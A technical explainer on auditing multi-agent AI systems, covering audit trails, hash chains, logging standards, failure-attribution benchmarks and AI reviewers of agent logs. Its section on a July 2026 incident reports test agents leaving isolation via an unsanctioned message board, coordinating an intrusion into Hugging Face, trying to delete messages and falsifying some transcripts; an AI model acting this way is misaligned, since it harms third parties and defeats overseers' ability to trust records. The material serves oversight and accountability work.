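The flowchart may also have had the hardest tasks, since each design in that comparison was tested on its own set of tasks. Wu and colleagues spread their tasks almost evenly over both conditions, which makes their comparison fairer, but they included no correct runs. To settle this, researchers would have to show people the same runs as a log, a graph and a checklist, with structural errors in some runs, errors of detail in others and no errors in the rest.

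Suh and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run into serious errors that no outline of steps would reveal. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another lost an entire experiment to a single wrong condition in the code, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. Wu and colleagues recommend linking every step to the exact data it used and produced. For the carton shortlist, the price lookup node should open the price list itself and ideally show the list's date.

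## Audit trails and what makes them evidence

Suppose the company signs a contract with the first supplier on the shortlist, and an outside auditor later examines the deal. A graph of the run may not satisfy the auditor, because the company's software drew it from files that the company's staff can edit.

The auditor needs an *audit trail*, which Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical events with people's decisions about them, such as approvals and exceptions. Someone may still be able to change a tamper-evident record, but not without leaving signs.

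### How an audit trail differs from other records

A company that uses agents usually already has other records of a run. Developers keep a *debugging log* to find faults and slow steps. They may store only a sample of runs, shorten long messages and delete everything after a few weeks, since a fault that matters will probably come up again. A *chat history* contains what the user and the agents wrote to each other, but often leaves out the tool calls, the agents' permissions and the instructions developers gave the agents in advance. An agent's own account is written by the same agent whose work is in question.

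One file can serve as both a debugging log and an audit trail if it contains enough information and someone protects it. More often, the facts exist but are scattered. In a hypothetical example from Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to search experiment records, configuration files and email threads to find out which version of the model gave the advice, with which instructions and on whose approval.

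*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. *Accountability* is the goal, and means that someone can determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system has *auditability* if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence. If a company's software never recorded who approved what, even excellent auditors may be unable to determine who was responsible.

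Ojewale and colleagues point out that even a complete trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. It could show that the researcher opened last year's price list and then copied the price, but not why the researcher settled for that list.

### What one entry should contain

Ojewale and colleagues designed their format mainly for the life of a model, from training to deployment. Nian and colleagues add what an auditor needs to know about agents at work. Together, their requirements suggest that an entry for a multi-agent run should contain:

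- the time of the event
- the agent or person who acted
- the authority for the action, meaning the request, instruction or permission behind it
- the inputs that the agent had seen
- the tool call, with its arguments and result
- the version of the model and of its instructions
- the parent event, meaning the earlier event that led to this one
- any human comment or approval

For the carton shortlist, three entries might look like this, if the trail followed only one supplier's price:

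| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Assigns the price lookup | Opens a price list and notes the price | Compares the table with the notes |
| Time (14 September 2026) | 09:02:10 | 09:04:31 | 09:11:05 |
| Acting agent | Planner | Researcher | Checker |
| Authority | Buyer's request no. 7 | Entry 1; permission to read public websites | Plan approved by the buyer |
| Inputs seen | Buyer's request | Planner's instruction, search results | Researcher's table and notes |
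| Tool call and result | None | Opened the supplier's list: dated 2025, €0.84 per carton, copy saved | Compared two files: no differences |
| Model and instructions | Model A, planner version 5 | Model A, researcher version 3 | Model A, checker version 2 |
| Parent event | Buyer's request | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
| Human comments and approvals | Buyer approved the plan, no comment | None | None |

From these entries, the auditor can see that the buyer approved the plan but nobody approved the price, and that the checker never saw the price list. The auditor can also look up version 3 of the researcher's instructions. If those instructions did not include a request for current prices, the person who wrote them shares the responsibility.

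When the buyer accepts the shortlist, that decision becomes another entry. Ojewale and colleagues want such entries to name who decided and to include the reason, scope, any conditions and supporting documents. An acceptance marked "subject to a current quote" would help the auditor and protect the buyer much more than a tick alone.

The parent event is especially important when agents work in a team. In an example by Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an add-on to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only B, nobody can tell who started the work or how the add-on became involved. When several agents jointly cause an outcome, the auditor needs a graph of which agents influenced which others, because a single chain of parent events is not enough.

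The trail should also include failures and refusals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

A log can list every action but leave out details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore measure *coverage*, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from *fidelity*, the average share of the necessary details kept for each recorded action. Suppose the researcher makes ten lookups, and an auditor needs four details of each: the tool's name, the page's address, the result and the instruction behind the lookup. A log that records only the tool's name for each lookup has 100% coverage but 25% fidelity.

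One missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the rule is "use only prices from the current quarter" and the log omits tool results, the auditor can't tell whether the researcher followed it. Logging a thousand more events in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they admit the result is not deep. A company should therefore list the rules it will want to check before it decides what to log.

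### A shared format for agent events

Agent programs may use different names for the same thing, which makes a mixed team hard to audit. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes *semantic conventions*, agreed names and meanings for the fields in a record. The basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers an agent's whole job, and under it are separate spans for each model call and tool call. The widely used coding assistants VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code already export data through OpenTelemetry.

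OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers much of the list above. It includes fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which may differ. The tree shows each event's parent.

However, the agent and tool fields in the April 2026 version do not include the authority for an action or a person's approval, so a company has to add these itself. By default, the software also leaves out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cites storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict who can read the content as reasons for this. With these defaults, the record of the supplier run would show that the researcher had used a web tool and how long this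 took, but not which price list it had opened.

For systems in regular use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. Developers can then look at timings and errors without seeing customers' messages, while an auditor with the right permission can open both.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a renamed field for the model's provider and a new span for a whole workflow. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project gave the conventions their own repository in June 2026 but had not made an official release there by 21 August. An auditor reading an old record therefore needs to know which version it follows.

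### How a hash chain reveals changes

A shared format makes a record easier to read but does not protect it from alteration. To protect it, software can use a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short value, the *hash*. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change normally gives a different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a common hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

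In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash and $H$ is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, for which Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

To see the effect in a simplified example, suppose the software turns the three supplier entries into the numbers 12, 84 and 35, and uses 7 as the starting hash. To get each new hash, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits of the result.

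| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 31 × 7 + 12 = 229 | 229 |
| 2 | 84 | 31 × 229 + 84 = 7,183 | 183 |
| 3 | 35 | 31 × 183 + 35 = 5,708 | 708 |

Someone now changes the date of the price list in entry 2 from 2025 to 2026, which turns the entry's number from 84 to 91. A program that recalculates the chain gets 190 for entry 2 and finds 183 in the file. If the forger replaces 183 with 190, the program finds a mismatch at entry 3 instead, because it now gets 925 and not 708. (With such a simple function, the forger could easily make a second change that cancels out the first. A function such as SHA-256 makes this infeasible.)

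Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At the second, an *append-only* record prevents users from deleting or reordering entries, but has no hashes to reveal a change within an entry. The third level uses a hash chain, which reveals such changes. The highest level adds *digital signatures*, values that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

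### What an intact chain leaves open

An intact chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the researcher's notes wrongly call the price current and the software logs them, the chain protects that false statement just as it would a true one. Here too, a tool's own result is better evidence than the agent's description of it.

The chain also can't show that the software recorded every event. If the researcher gets a price through an unlogged channel, there will be no entry and no visible gap. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software numbers only what it records. Marking the start and end of each phase of the work might help, since a missing marker would at least give a reviewer a reason to investigate. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

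Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate the chain. In the toy example, the forger changes entry 2 and replaces 183 with 190 and 708 with 925, and every link fits again. Removing the end is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3. Replaying the chain reveals such a cut only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying also reveals it.

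The company can solve this by giving somebody else a copy of the latest hash. If the auditor received 708 on the day of the run, neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 925, nor the shortened one, which ends in 183, will match. The auditor doesn't need the entries for this, so the company can keep its prices confidential. The copy protects only the entries made before it, and only once the company has sent it. If the company sends one hash every evening, its staff can still rewrite the morning's entries in the afternoon.

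Signatures have a similar weakness, because anyone who gets the key can sign a rewritten record. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old record can show that nobody has changed it since the signing, but not that it was accurate until then.

The agents themselves should not be able to change or switch off the record of their actions. One solution is to put a separate program between the agents and their tools, which logs each request before passing it on and each result when it comes back. Nian and colleagues report tests of such a program, Aegis, which can also block a request or hold it until a person decides. Aegis delayed tool calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It signed its records and linked them in a hash chain.

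This is good evidence that protected records need not slow agents down. Aegis is less convincing for teams of agents, because it records which agent made a call but not the full chain of instructions behind it. The evidence also comes from Aegis's developers, who have not yet fully audited a working system.

Little can replace a usable record when none exists. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text as agents write it, so that someone with the key can later infer which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identities, its score for attributing work to the right agent fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too weak a basis for holding anyone responsible.

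### What the record costs

The largest entries are usually the inputs an agent has seen, because a model typically reads the conversation so far before each step. If the software saves the full input every time, it saves the first message again at every step. The 90-message run described at the beginning had a log of 7,230 words. If all messages were equally long and each step's agent read the whole conversation, the saved inputs and outputs would total about 329,000 words, or 45 times the length of the log. Software can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and referring to it afterwards. Screenshots and downloaded files take up much more space, but they may be the best evidence. For example, a saved copy of the old price list would still be available after the supplier had replaced it.

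Privacy is harder to deal with. An agent may read emails, customer records and personnel files in a single run, and the trail brings together information that the company otherwise keeps apart. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and identifiers, to the text. They also want the company to log who opens the trail, and they warn against using it to monitor employees.

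These recommendations can conflict with the purpose of the trail. If the company stores only a hash of the price list, an auditor can check whether a copy from elsewhere is the same document, but can't read the date from the hash, which is almost useless if no copy survives. Nian and colleagues suggest several compromises, such as removing sensitive passages or restricting access, but have not established which preserve enough detail for an audit.

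If the researcher logs in to a supplier's website, the tool's arguments may include the password, which would be hard to remove from a record that nobody can alter and that has copies in several places. The software therefore has to remove secrets before it writes the entry, and should note that it has removed something. OpenTelemetry's design lets a company insert its own code to change the content before the software records it. If a password gets through anyway, changing it is safer than trying to delete every copy.

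The company also has to decide how long to keep the trail, apart from any legal duty to keep logs. A contract dispute can arise long after companies usually delete debugging logs, but personal data should not be stored indefinitely. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, so the company can store the content separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the content later without breaking the chain. If the content is easy to guess, such as a name or a price, the software should add random characters before calculating the hash and delete them along with the content. Otherwise, someone could hash likely names or prices until one matched.

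### The July 2026 incident as a test of records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

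The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which the agents had set up inside a store for software packages, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning. From these, they reconstructed the attack, traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and identified the main coordinators. They also picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with one particular agent, sometimes through others. They could not have seen this in a record that left out the instructions behind each action.

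The transcripts, however, gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators developed a method to estimate them.

The investigators also used the two sources to check how complete the transcripts were. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, and some broke off early, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. The supplier's auditor could use the same method by comparing the researcher's trace with the company's record of the websites its computers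 had opened.

Wijk and colleagues were less certain about the copy of the board. OpenAI estimated that it contained at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package store. The investigators found this plausible but didn't examine it closely. Agents had also exchanged some files through other services. Some agents had tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators saw no attempt succeed and thought extensive changes unlikely, but could not rule them out. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. Earlier copies, stored out of the agents' reach, would have been a much better basis for comparison.

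Agents had also falsified about 7% of the transcripts examined in places, on a small scale.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the limits of this set in a draft, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. The additional data led them to expand and revise their report substantially. An auditor who receives only a selection should therefore ask how the company made it, even if nobody has altered the entries.

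The agreed questions were mostly about what the agents had done and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the investigators audited the agents' behaviour, but the findings alone do not establish which people were accountable for allowing it.

The volume of the records was another obstacle. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it. The investigators say the agents were often unreliable. They found several errors late and expect that others remain.

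## AI systems that read the record for people

METR's investigators had AI agents do most of the reading because the records were so long. A company with much shorter records can also have too much to read once its agents complete many runs. The 90-message run described at the beginning had a log of 7,230 words, which takes about 30 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day can get through 12 such runs. If the company's agents complete 1,000 a day, it needs 84 reviewers to read the logs.

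Working out what went wrong is slow even when the logs are short. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours in total looking for the cause of failure in 184 failed runs. That is about 27 minutes per run, although 126 of the runs had no more than ten steps. If an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts took 30–40 minutes per trace. They can't have read every word, because the raw file of an average web-research trace had about 287,000 tokens, which would take some 15 hours to read as ordinary prose.

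An *AI reader* is a language model that reads traces for a reviewer. It can read all 1,000 runs, but the reviewer then has to know how much to rely on it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step that caused a wrong result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after someone has corrected agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ and adjusted the later steps to match. The mistake is decisive if

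$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

In the supplier run, the researcher's use of last year's price list is decisive, because the ranking would have been right with the current price. The checker's failure to look at the website is decisive too, if a proper check would have sent the researcher back. The rule selects the researcher's mistake because it came first. But the planner acted even earlier and never asked for current prices, and the definition doesn't settle whether that was a mistake. The three experts were also unsure about 15–30% of their own answers and had to settle these by discussion, so a score on their data measures agreement with a panel's verdict.

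The cause of a failure can also be hard to find because it often looks harmless. A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it goes wrong, but an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' numerical representations of each step in a failed run and found that the decisive step looked much like the others.

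### Five ways to search a log

The simplest method is to give a model the request and the whole log, and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. The model can take later events into account, but it may lose track of details in a long log. In step-by-step reading, the model sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. This helps it focus on each step, but it may stop at a harmless mistake because it hasn't seen the consequences.

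Bisection is a compromise in which the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step remains. A 90-message log takes at most seven rounds, but if the model chooses the wrong half in the first round, it can no longer find the mistake. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, warns that any method that narrows the evidence too early has this weakness.

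A replay can test the opinions these three methods produce. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works through a failed run from the first step. At each step, a model that has been given the right answer proposes a small correction without revealing the solution. The agents continue from there, and the program checks the new result. The program identifies the decisive error as the first step where a correction leads to success. For a 90-step run, this could take 90 partial reruns, equal to about 45 full ones. The agents also need a test copy of any outside system they act on.

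A rerun can also succeed by luck, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent redo a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, instead of relying on a single result.

The last method compares failed runs with successful ones. *Spectrum-based* attribution comes from software testing, where code is suspicious if it runs mainly in failed tests. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe a method called FAMAS that repeats the same task and gives each agent and action a suspicion score. Suppose the supplier team repeats its task 20 times and gets it wrong 12 times. If the researcher opened the old price list in 11 of the 12 wrong runs but only one of the eight right ones, that step is suspicious. The checker's comparison appears in all 20 runs, so it does not look suspicious, even though a better check would have prevented most of the failures. Comparing runs suggests a cause, and people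 can then see the suspected step's effect by changing it and rerunning the task.

### The benchmarks of 2025

Zhang, Yin and colleagues turned their 184 runs into a benchmark, Who&When. Most of the runs came from small teams that a program had assembled for a single question, and 58 came from Magentic-One. With GPT-4o as the AI reader and no access to the right answer, the results were:

| Method | Assembled teams: right agent | Assembled teams: exact step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: exact step |
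|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Bisection | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, but all three did worse than chance at finding the exact step in the assembled teams' short runs. In the longest Magentic-One logs, which had 93–130 steps, they almost never found it.

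The errors partly cancelled out across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent most often at fault. A developer deciding which agent to improve could therefore use an AI reader even if it is too unreliable to explain any single run.

TRAIL sets a harder task, closer to a human reviewer's. The AI reader has to find every error in a trace and give its location and type. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from a team of web-research agents and some from a single coding agent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the web-research traces and 5% on the coding traces for getting both location and type right. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces, which were too long for them. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

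### Where the methods stand in 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on more than 2,000 examples made from replays and deliberately damaged runs. When it wasn't given the task's correct answer, the model found the exact step where the error occurred in 21% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, compared with 19% for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

One of their cases resembles the supplier run. A team gave the wrong answer when asked which region had the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. An untrained small model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The trained model traced it to step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

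*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods using three recent Chinese models. One method, AgentRx, checks the run against a set of constraints, then gives the confirmed violations to a model that judges the cause. DeFA itself builds a graph of which step used what, looks for suspicious steps, and traces their sources and effects. The table shows the range across the three models. The last column is for Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted the errors.

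| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% | 66–72% |
| Bisection | 55–64% | 32–38% | 64–70% |
| AgentRx | 50–60% | 36–40% | 64–69% |
| DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 76–80% |

Some of the progress comes from better models. Bisection found the exact step in 7–24% of runs with GPT-4o, depending on the team and on whether the model knew the right answer. That rose to 32–38% with the 2026 models. The comparison doesn't include the leading American models, which may do better. However, DeFA's developers ran the comparison themselves. Even DeFA named the wrong step in about half of the Who&When runs and identified the type of error in only 34–41% of the Who&When Pro runs.

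Who&When and Who&When Pro contain only failed runs, so they can test how well an AI reader explains a known failure but not how often it would find fault with a good run.

### The audit sub-agent

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that trade shares and other assets. A firm must be able to explain a trade afterwards, but its agents trade continuously and people can't read every decision. The survey proposes an AI reader called an *audit sub-agent*, a language model that works between ordinary software and a human auditor. This design limits how much people have to take on trust.

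The software keeps the records, reruns decisions on identical inputs, and compares the trading agent's books with the broker's. The audit sub-agent reads this material, decides which cases need attention, reconstructs the order of events, and drafts findings. For each finding, it must cite the supporting records by number and state how strong that evidence is. An internal auditor or a supervisor then checks and signs the findings.

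Ren and colleagues illustrate such a review with an invented case. On day 1, a trading agent receives a false headline about NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review, which follows the records back to the headline, missing from the news agency's own feed, and forward to the two orders that relied on it. An unrelated bond trade on day 4 is not affected. The broker's statement shows that the firm owns 2,800 shares, not the 3,000 in the agent's books, because only part of the day 5 order went through.

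For the carton shortlist, a draft finding might read: "The first supplier's price comes from a list dated 2025 (entry 2). The checker compared two files and did not consult a newer source (entry 3)." The reviewer can then open two entries instead of reading the whole log. Ordinary software could have found this error only if someone had written a rule about the age of price lists, so a language model is more useful for problems that nobody foresaw.

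Rerunning a decision may not show what happened the first time. Ren and colleagues cite a study with more than 4,700 reruns of financial agents, in which leading models were only 50–96% repeatable on identical inputs. If a rerun gives a different result, the cause could be chance, an updated model or a changed input. An auditor can narrow down the cause only if the record includes the model's version and settings.

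Ren and colleagues have not tested the audit sub-agent. They suggest measuring whether it finds faults that the software alone would miss, and whether reviewers reach correct conclusions faster without deferring to its summaries. The attribution benchmarks can't measure the effect on reviewers because they test AI readers without human users.

### Does this only move the problem to another model?

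One objection to using an AI reader is that the company then has to trust it instead of the agents. Ren and colleagues accept that a language model auditing another one produces another unverified account unless its conclusions rest on records. They also cite an experiment in which AI monitors looked for rule-breaking by financial agents. The monitors had relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without those names, their detection score fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler program did better.

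Ren and colleagues would make the AI reader independent by giving it read-only access, so it can't change the records, and using a model from a different family, which is less likely to miss the same errors. Suppose the checker and the AI reader each miss 30% of wrong prices. Only 9% get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 30% do if they miss the same ones, in which case the AI reader adds nothing. A model from a different family still needs evidence beyond the researcher's notes.

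A finding is easier to check when the AI reader cites the record behind it. Software can reject a finding that cites a record that doesn't exist, much as the system by Vineis and colleagues discards statements without support in the trace. A person still has to judge whether the record supports the finding. Citations also don't help people find errors the AI reader missed, because it writes no findings about them. To find those errors, people have to read some of the runs that the AI reader passed.

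### How much a random sample can show

The sample has to be random. If reviewers pick the runs that look odd, they learn little about errors in runs that look normal. If a share $p$ of a large number of runs is faulty, a random sample of $n$ runs contains at least one faulty run with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 2% of runs are faulty, a sample of 50 has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of containing at least one faulty run. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of 149. A reviewer who reads 12 runs a day would need just over four days for 50 runs and more than 12 days for 149.

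A reviewer may also overlook the faulty run. With the unaided reviewer from the first constructed example, who rejected 70% of wrong shortlists, the chance of finding an error in the sample of 50 falls from 64% to 51%. Finding no errors in a sample is therefore weak reassurance. Even if reviewers overlook nothing, 50 good runs in a row rule out only fault rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

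When an AI reader catches most faulty runs, the few it misses are harder to find by random sampling. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and the reader flags 14 of them along with 46 good ones. Six faulty runs remain among the 940 it passed, and a random sample of 50 has only a 28% chance of including any of them. A company can still estimate the rate of missed errors by combining samples over several weeks, but it shouldn't rely on sampling to catch a particular expensive mistake. For that, it may be better to have a person read every run above a certain contract value.

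### Planted errors

A company can measure how many errors an AI reader catches faster by planting them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues take a successful run, corrupt one action, let the agents continue, and keep the new run if its result is wrong, so they know which step caused the failure. If an AI reader finds 34 of 40 such errors, its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%. If 2% of runs contain an error, a random sample would need around 2,000 runs to include 40 errors. The company also has to mix in good runs to measure false alarms. Ren and colleagues propose counting both the affected decisions that a review finds and the unaffected ones it wrongly flags.

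The result may be too optimistic, because planted errors seem to be easier to find than natural ones. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the same models reading the whole log found the exact step in 68–72% of runs with planted errors, but in only 15–18% of the Who&When runs, where the errors arose naturally. The tasks also differed, and some of the experts' verdicts in Who&When may be debatable, so planting may not explain the whole gap.

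The planted errors should therefore resemble the ones the company fears. For example, the company could replace a current price list with an old one from the same website and let the agents finish the shortlist, in a copy of the system that can't place orders. This would be a better test than deleting a supplier from the table, which would be too easy to notice. The company can also give the same runs to the person who signs the findings. If the AI reader has missed the old price, the company will see whether that person opens the price list or signs anyway.

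## Follow-up comments and further runs

A buyer who opens the price list and sees last year's date still has to get the shortlist corrected. The buyer is looking at the researcher's table, which lists suppliers in the order the researcher found them, and writes, "The price in row 3 is out of date." The supplier in row 3 of that table is first in the final ranking.

A follow-up comment is part of a *refinement cycle*, one round of review, comment and further work. Before the agents can act on the comment, the software has to determine which part of the earlier run it refers to, what the agents remember, what kind of new run it starts and what ends that new run.

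### One comment, four choices

A comment can refer to the result, a message or an agent. If the buyer selects the price in the table, the software can send the supplier's name with the comment. If the buyer types the comment into a chat window instead, an agent that reads the final ranking may change the price of the supplier in third place, which was already right. Attaching the comment to the researcher's message about the price shows the agents where the error started. A comment on the researcher becomes a standing instruction for later runs, such as "Always record the date of a price list." Trace2Flow lets people change a step in a graph instead of commenting on a message, but this brought no clear gain in its follow-up tasks.

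Standing instructions need some control, because a badly worded one affects every later run. Ferris and Bonilla's *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents wrote for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Each session starts fresh, but the main agent first rereads a rulebook of lessons from earlier sessions. Agents can propose new lessons, and the operator decides which ones to keep.

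The agents' memory of the first run can help or mislead them. With the full history, they keep the good prices and know which list to avoid, but they also keep the researcher's notes, where the old price may be marked as current. A summary is shorter but may omit the list's date. Restoring a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agents' state, can return the team to a point before the price lookup. The agents then have no record of the old list and may well open it again, unless the software adds the buyer's comment to the restored state.

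Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tested a compromise between keeping everything and starting over. Their program, Loci, repairs the memory of an assistant that has misunderstood its user. In one example, a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes the opposite. When the user rejects the proposed flight, Loci estimates what the user might have wanted and gives each earlier note $i$ a score:

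$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1-\ell_i(x)]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants option $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the note allows that option and 0 if it rules it out. The score is the probability that the note rules out the option the user wants. If evening flights have a combined probability of 80% after the rejection, the mistaken note scores 0.8. Loci deletes notes with a high score, asks the user about those with a medium score and keeps the rest.

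Across four subject areas, assistants using Loci needed 46–79% fewer further exchanges to reach the right answer than those using the best alternative tested. Loci is meant for cases where the assistant misunderstood what the user wanted. It could help if the buyer had wanted prices that included delivery, but it isn't designed to detect an outdated fact taken from a website.

After a comment, the agents can continue where they stopped, branch off from an earlier point or start again. Continuing is quickest, but agents that take the comment literally might correct the price and leave the supplier on the shortlist, where it no longer belongs. To avoid this, the planner has to rank all the suppliers again, including those that just missed the list. Branching from before the lookup repeats the lookup and the ranking, and keeps the first version for comparison. Starting again also repeats the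 lookups that were correct, and any of them could go wrong this time.

A follow-up run needs its own termination condition. When a stopped AutoGen team resumes, its turn counter resets, so a turn limit doesn't restrict the number of refinement cycles. For the shortlist, a more useful condition is that every price has a source dated this quarter, because software can check that.

Limiting repetition is especially important when software triggers new work without human involvement. On the healthcare platform, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

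### Review loops in Airflow and on pull requests

Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data-processing jobs, has an optional review loop for agents. Its *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* describes a chat window where a reviewer approves the agent's output, rejects it or requests changes. After a request for changes, the agent, which still has its earlier messages and tool results in memory, produces a new version. Airflow numbers and stores each version and each comment, so a reader can match comments to versions.

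By default, the reviewer sees at most five versions, including the original. They can request changes to the first four but must approve or reject the fifth. If they request changes to the fifth, the task fails without another call to the model. The limit on versions prevents an endless loop, but a reviewer could be tempted to approve a faulty fifth version. Developers can also set a total time limit for all the rounds.

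Airflow keeps the agent's memory in the running process, so the task occupies one of the system's work slots throughout the review. If the buyer doesn't review the shortlist until the next morning, the slot stays occupied overnight.

Software projects provide thousands of real follow-up comments. A coding agent often submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code. Reviewers can comment on individual lines, and the agent can then revise the change. This can repeat until a maintainer merges the pull request into the project or closes it.

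Most merged pull requests from agents go through no visible feedback loop. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 of them from popular open-source projects and found no such loop in 288. In 28, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comment, and in another 28, reviewers changed the code themselves. The other 20 were unclear. Reviewers stepped in on 29 of 49 merged pull requests from the agent Copilot but only one of 167 from OpenAI Codex. Projects' review habits may explain part of the difference. A merge without comments could mean that the work was good or that nobody looked closely.

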